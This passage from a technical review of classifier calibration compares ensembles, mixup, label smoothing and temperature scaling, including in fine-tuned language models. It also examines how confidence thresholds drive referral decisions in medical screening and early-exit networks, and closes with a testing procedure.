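| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60 | 28 | 2.72 | 1.39 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 411 | 41 | 40 | 4.04 | 1.39 |

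The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than their members, but with few training examples they were still badly overconfident. On the last set, the ECE was 40 per cent. If all of that error is overconfidence, the mean confidence was about 81 per cent, twice the accuracy. On the last three sets, the log loss was worse than it would have been if every class had been given equal probability. Temperature scaling with a well-chosen temperature would at least have avoided that, but Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph did not apply it.

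The LoRA vision transformers of Mühlematter and colleagues had the opposite problem on CIFAR-100, because there the members were almost calibrated before averaging.

The language ensembles may also have stayed overconfident because their members were similar. The members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial values of their adapters and the order of the training data. Data order contributed more to the ensemble's gains than adapter initialization did. MC-dropout with a single adapter gave only marginal improvements.

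Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph also combined ensembles with three ways of limiting fine-tuning: stopping early, penalizing predictions that differ from the pretrained model's, and applying very strong weight decay to one of the two adapter matrices. When applied strongly, the first two could eliminate the benefit of averaging, because the ensemble members hardly moved from the pretrained model. Weight decay kept more of the benefit, and together with averaging it consistently gave the best log loss, though it often reduced accuracy.

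Distillation can give a single model some of the benefit of an ensemble without running several models. Xie and colleagues trained one model to match two teachers, with a temperature chosen on validation data. This lowered raw ECE in all nine of their main comparisons and did better than mixup in seven. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 9.1 per cent with distillation, 12.8 with mixup and 17.4 with plain fine-tuning.

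### Averaging over rephrased prompts

One can also ask a single model the same question in several ways and average the answers. This works like label-preserving augmentation at test time, since a rephrased question should have the same answer. The simplest version in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, averages the probabilities from all the prompts with equal weight, as an ensemble does with its members. Averaging over rephrased questions should therefore improve an overconfident model's calibration, but it can make a calibrated model underconfident.

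Published results are mostly favourable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared ways of drawing varied answers from Llama 2. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Paraphrasing the question improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and sampling across more paraphrases helped more than sampling repeatedly from one wording.

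*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested averaging over rephrased instructions in robot controllers, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Averaging lowered calibration error on all three groups of tasks and by both measures used. The result held for three ways of generating the rephrasings, two of which had to keep the words "pick" and "place". Using more rephrasings generally helped.

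### The untested combination

None of these studies tests mixup and ensembles together in a language model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph cite Park and Caragea's mixup as a method that could be combined with their ensembles, but they didn't test the combination. The closest experiment is by Lin and colleagues, who learned a probability distribution over adapter weights and drew several sets of weights from it, much like an ensemble. They trained with label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and reported reductions in ECE of up to 84 per cent. Soft labels and randomly drawn weights can work well together in fine-tuned language models, though that figure doesn't separate their effects.

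The results for single models suggest when combining mixup with ensembling would make predictions underconfident. After mixup, Llama 3 8B still had an ECE of 10.5 per cent on ARC-Challenge, so if that error is mostly overconfidence, averaging several such models would probably help. Qwen3 8B had an ECE of only 1.3 per cent on ARC-Easy, so averaging could easily make it underconfident. The harm would probably be small, because an ensemble of models with 97.5 per cent accuracy could gain little accuracy and its members would seldom disagree.

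## Decisions that depend on confidence in safety-relevant systems

Some systems use a classifier's confidence to decide what happens next. A screening programme can clear a sample automatically when confidence is above a threshold and refer the rest to a doctor. A driving system can ask the driver to take over when confidence is low. A network on a small device can stop computing once an early prediction is confident enough. In all three, overconfidence lets errors through, and underconfidence sends too many inputs to the slower or more expensive alternative.

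### A threshold of 0.9

The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs as much as $c$ reviews by a person, and the reviewer is always right. Acting on a case with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$ reviews, while referring it costs one. The system should therefore act when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

A threshold of 0.9 makes sense when an error costs as much as ten reviews.

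Now give 1,000 cases to the three classifiers from the earlier example, which are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently. They agree on 520 cases and are wrong on 8 of those. On the other 480 the majority is wrong 96 times. The results at a threshold of 0.9 are:

| System | Confidence (%) | Cases acted on | Errors among them | Cases referred | Total cost (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
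| One overconfident classifier | 95 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| One calibrated classifier | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Untreated average of three | 80 or 60 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average with correct probabilities | 98.5 or 80 | 520 | 8 | 480 | 560 |

Without temperature scaling, the averaged probabilities lead to a referral in every case, so running three networks has no benefit over running one. Temperature scaling after averaging leads to the same decisions as the correct probabilities.

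Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would also work, because the system would then act on the same 520 cases using the untreated average. An operator who chooses the threshold by counting errors on held-out cases therefore doesn't need calibrated confidence, as long as the safer cases have the higher values. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from a cost calculation or when a doctor reads the number. It also helps when costs change, since the operator can compute a new threshold without collecting new labelled cases.

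### Networks that stop early

*ADC-RANet* tests mixup in a system that acts on a threshold. The underlying network, RANet, has eight exits, and the later ones work at higher image resolution. The table shows some of them for CIFAR-100 at a threshold of 80 per cent, with a mixing strength of 2. Confidence gaps are in points:

| Exit | Images leaving, plain (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap | Images leaving, mixup (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
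|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 87.7 | −7 | 41.3 | 95.1 | −1 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 65.6 | −29 | 12.9 | 85.7 | −10 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 47.2 | −46 | 4.3 | 72.1 | −22 |
| 8 (last) | 5.3 | 26.7 | −40 | 24.8 | 42.2 | −11 |

Without mixup, RANet stopped too early on many images it got wrong. With mixup, the first exit was almost calibrated and more images continued to later exits. Weighting each exit's accuracy by its share of images gives an overall accuracy of 73.7 per cent without mixup and 76.5 per cent with it. But average computation per image rose from 32 to 48 million operations, because almost five times as many images reached the last exit.

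These figures don't show that mixup makes RANet better at deciding when to stop. The last exit became 2 points more accurate on the full test set, which could account for much of the gain. The plain network would also compute longer and make fewer early mistakes with a higher threshold. A fair test would compare the two at equal computation, but *ADC-RANet* makes this comparison only for its complete system, which also changes the architecture and adds distillation.

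Temperature scaling hardly helped, leaving the gap at the first exit at −7 points and reducing the gap at the fourth only from −46 to −39. The likely reason is that the images leaving at each exit are selected by confidence. The reported gaps seem to cover only these images, since some gaps would otherwise imply confidence above 100 per cent. An image leaves at the fourth exit only if the first three predictions had low confidence and the fourth has high confidence. Such images are harder than average, so an exit that is calibrated on the whole test set can still be badly overconfident on the images that leave there.

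### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A referral system works well if its errors are concentrated among its least confident predictions. Researchers call this task selective classification or failure detection. They measure it with the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted cases against coverage, the share of cases accepted. A lower area under this curve (AURC) is better. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so assigning confidence at random scores 50 per cent.

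A classifier can be well calibrated but rank its predictions poorly, or the reverse. One of the three classifiers in the example is perfectly calibrated at 80 per cent, but its AUROC is 50 per cent because its confidence never varies. Averaging the three raises AUROC to 75 per cent but makes calibration much worse. Temperature scaling then repairs the calibration and leaves AUROC at 75 per cent, because it changes both confidence levels without changing their order.

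Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. At 89.6 per cent accuracy, the average of three real systems, the ideal system could act on 896 of 1,000 cases without an error. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the real systems' shortfall to ambiguous inputs, limited models, poor ranking of predictions by confidence, small samples, and a remainder that includes shifts in the data. Recalibration can't improve the ranking if it preserves the order of confidences. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change that order somewhat, but the benefit is small.

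The experiments on CIFAR-100 used a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-50. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the selective classifiers' shortfall almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most. Even so, the shortfall grew as the data shifted, both on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a different hospital.

An ensemble can be worth using even when averaging harms its calibration, because temperature scaling can correct the confidence level afterwards but can't improve the ranking of predictions.

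### Eye scans and Pap smears

In their study of small training sets, Rahaman and Thiery used 5,000 eye photographs for the task of detecting diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). Raising the mixing strength from 0 to 0.9 generally made single networks less confident, as it did on their other datasets. They then averaged the predictions of 30 networks trained with a mixing strength of 1.

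The choice of scaling procedure mattered less here than on CIFAR-10. ECE was roughly between 2 and 5 per cent for all procedures, and log loss differed by only about 2 per cent. The paper's general recommendation to scale after averaging still applies, but the benefit for this task is modest. The study did not simulate referrals, so the effect on a doctor's workload is unknown.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, did study referral. They fine-tuned two small vision transformers, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M, to separate normal from abnormal cells in 917 images. Each image served as a test image once in five rounds of cross-validation. They scaled each network's confidence on held-out images and then averaged the two:

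| Measure | Swin-Tiny | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| ECE after scaling (%) | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error (%) | 18.3 | 72.8 |
| Abnormal images classified as normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal images classified as abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The ensemble ranked its errors better in all five rounds but was worse calibrated in four of them. Albzour and Lam attribute both results to averaging, which dilutes one network's confident mistakes but also pulls confidence towards the middle.

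The loss of calibration was probably avoidable. Both networks were underconfident before scaling, with fitted temperatures of 0.66 and 0.59, possibly because they were trained with label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Scaling them separately and then averaging their predictions would probably make the ensemble underconfident again. Fitting another temperature to the averaged predictions could have corrected this and, with two classes, would not have changed the ranking within a round.

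At 72.8 per cent coverage, a person would review about 249 images and see all 25 of the ensemble's errors, including the 14 missed abnormalities. Such coverage figures are fragile because each depends on a single image, the most confident mistake, and one can find the threshold only by looking at the test labels. The lower AURC in every round is stronger evidence.

The difference in missed abnormalities is only four images, so it may be due to chance. It is still a reason to look at the two kinds of error separately, because AURC counts a missed abnormality the same as a false alarm. The dataset also has almost three abnormal images for each normal one, whereas most samples in a screening programme are normal. A threshold chosen on these images would need new tests before clinical use.

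### Soft labels and failure detection

If soft labels push easy and hard images towards the same moderate confidence, they should make errors harder to detect. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested this with several calibration methods, averaging three runs for each network. AUROC in per cent was:

| Dataset and network | Plain | Mixup | Label smoothing |
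|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 93.2 | 91.2 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9 | 91.2 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 87.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5 | 86.3 | 85.3 |

Mixup reduced the ECE of the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.1 to 3.0 per cent, but it also lowered AUROC by almost 4 points. The network therefore became worse at ranking cases for referral, although anyone judging it by ECE would have thought the opposite. Label smoothing lowered AUROC about twice as much on this network, and more than that on the others.

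Mixup does less harm on CIFAR-100. AUROC fell by a point or less, and AURC improved for three of the four networks, probably because they also made fewer mistakes. Even on CIFAR-10, the harm depends on the threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of correct predictions, mixup reduced the share of wrong predictions that were also accepted for all four networks, from 45 to 41 per cent for the ResNet-110. But AURC got worse for all four, so mixup seems to do most of its damage among the most confident predictions, which matter most to a system with a strict threshold.

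Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found a similar pattern for label smoothing on larger tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a pixel-labelling network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They changed only the amount of smoothing and left out mixup because it also alters the labels. Smoothing could slightly lower the error rate when the system accepted every case, but raised it when the system accepted only cases with high enough confidence. With errors limited to 1 per cent on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could accept almost no images.

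In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road. The network trained with smoothing was extremely confident there, but the one trained without it was much less certain, so a system could have flagged its mistake.

Unfamiliar images made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth, 9,088 images:

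| Smoothing $\varepsilon$ | Sketches accepted | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0 |

Label smoothing lowers confidence overall, yet it led the system to accept more sketches and get more of them wrong. Even the common setting of 0.1 almost tripled the number of errors.

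Their explanation comes from the gradient of the training loss. Let $q$ be the true probability that the predicted class is right and $K$ the number of classes. Compared with one-class labels, smoothing adds a downward push on the highest logit of

$$\varepsilon\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.099 for a prediction that is 99 per cent likely to be right, but only 0.050 for one that is 50 per cent likely. Smoothing therefore holds down the top logit more when the prediction is more likely to be right. Consistent with this, when the ResNet-50 was trained with smoothing, its wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones made with the same confidence. Without smoothing, the top logits were about the same.

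This suggests a repair that needs no retraining. Logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed earlier, replaces confidence with the highest logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^r\right)^{1/r}}$$

Before computing the score $s$, one subtracts the mean from the logits and chooses $r$ on held-out data. For a given confidence, the score is lower when the top logit is higher, which is where a smoothed network tends to be wrong. Using this score greatly improved error detection for smoothed networks and hardly changed it for the others. Because $s$ is not a probability, an operator has to find the threshold on held-out cases. Whether the method also works for mixup is an open question.

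Zhu and colleagues instead change training to look for flat minima, sets of weights where small changes barely affect the loss, on the theory that correct predictions there have a larger margin over the alternatives. Their method averages the weights over the course of training and uses a loss that penalizes sensitivity to small weight changes. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 90.8 to 93.8 per cent and ECE fell from 4.1 to 0.5 per cent. On corrupted images, AUROC rose from 79.5 to 84.7 per cent. A single network can therefore improve in both calibration and ranking.

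### The cost of several networks

An ensemble of three networks needs three times the computation of one network for every case. In the example with 1,000 cases, the two extra networks reduce the total cost from 1,000 reviews to 560, so they are worth running if one network costs less than 0.22 of a review per case. A doctor's time is far more expensive than running a network, so the computation would rarely be an obstacle in a hospital.

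However, the benefit depends on the networks making different mistakes. In the earlier variation of the example, where the three networks share most of their errors, they agree on 880 of the 1,000 cases but are right on only 83 per cent of those. With correct probabilities and a threshold of 0.9, the system has to refer all 1,000 cases, so the extra networks do not avoid any referrals. The result would seldom be this stark in practice, because real networks' confidence also varies from case to case, but an ensemble of near-copies brings little benefit for the extra computation. The two Pap smear networks had different architectures, which may be why averaging only two of them helped so much.

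Limits on computing time and energy can rule out an ensemble on a phone or in a car, and networks with early exits are one alternative. On ImageNet, the complete system in *ADC-RANet* came close to the accuracy of ResNet and DenseNet ensembles with much less computation. That comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the system's confidence separates correct predictions from errors as well as an ensemble's does.

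### A testing procedure

These results suggest the following tests for a system that acts on confidence:

1. Measure the signed gap of the complete system on the cases it will actually decide. Calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble, and RANet's later exits were far more overconfident on the images they decided than the first exit was.

2. Repeat the measurement for each class and on shifted data. Easy and hard classes needed different treatment in the CAMixup experiments, and opposite errors on clean and corrupted images can cancel out in the overall gap.

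3. With an ensemble, average first and then fit one temperature on held-out cases. This order gave Rahaman and Thiery a much lower ECE on CIFAR-100 than scaling each member first. If the data are likely to shift, test both orders on shifted cases, because Roschewitz and colleagues got better results there by scaling first.

4. Check log loss or the Brier score, and check the ranking of errors separately. ECE missed the damage that mixup did to ranking on CIFAR-10, and it would have favoured the single Pap smear network over an ensemble that ranked errors better. If the system will use a strict threshold, look at the error rate there as well as at AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

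5. Choose the threshold on one set of cases and count the errors on another, separating the kinds of error that have different costs. If 300 accepted cases contain no errors, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. This doesn't hold if one picked the threshold by looking at the same cases, as with the 72.8 per cent coverage in the Pap smear study.

6. Run the tests again whenever any part of the system changes, including the training recipe. Label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention using it, according to Xia and colleagues, so a new pretrained network can bring worse error detection along with higher accuracy. Replacing a single network with an ensemble is also a reason to reconsider mixup and label smoothing, given the harm that Wen and colleagues found in such combinations.
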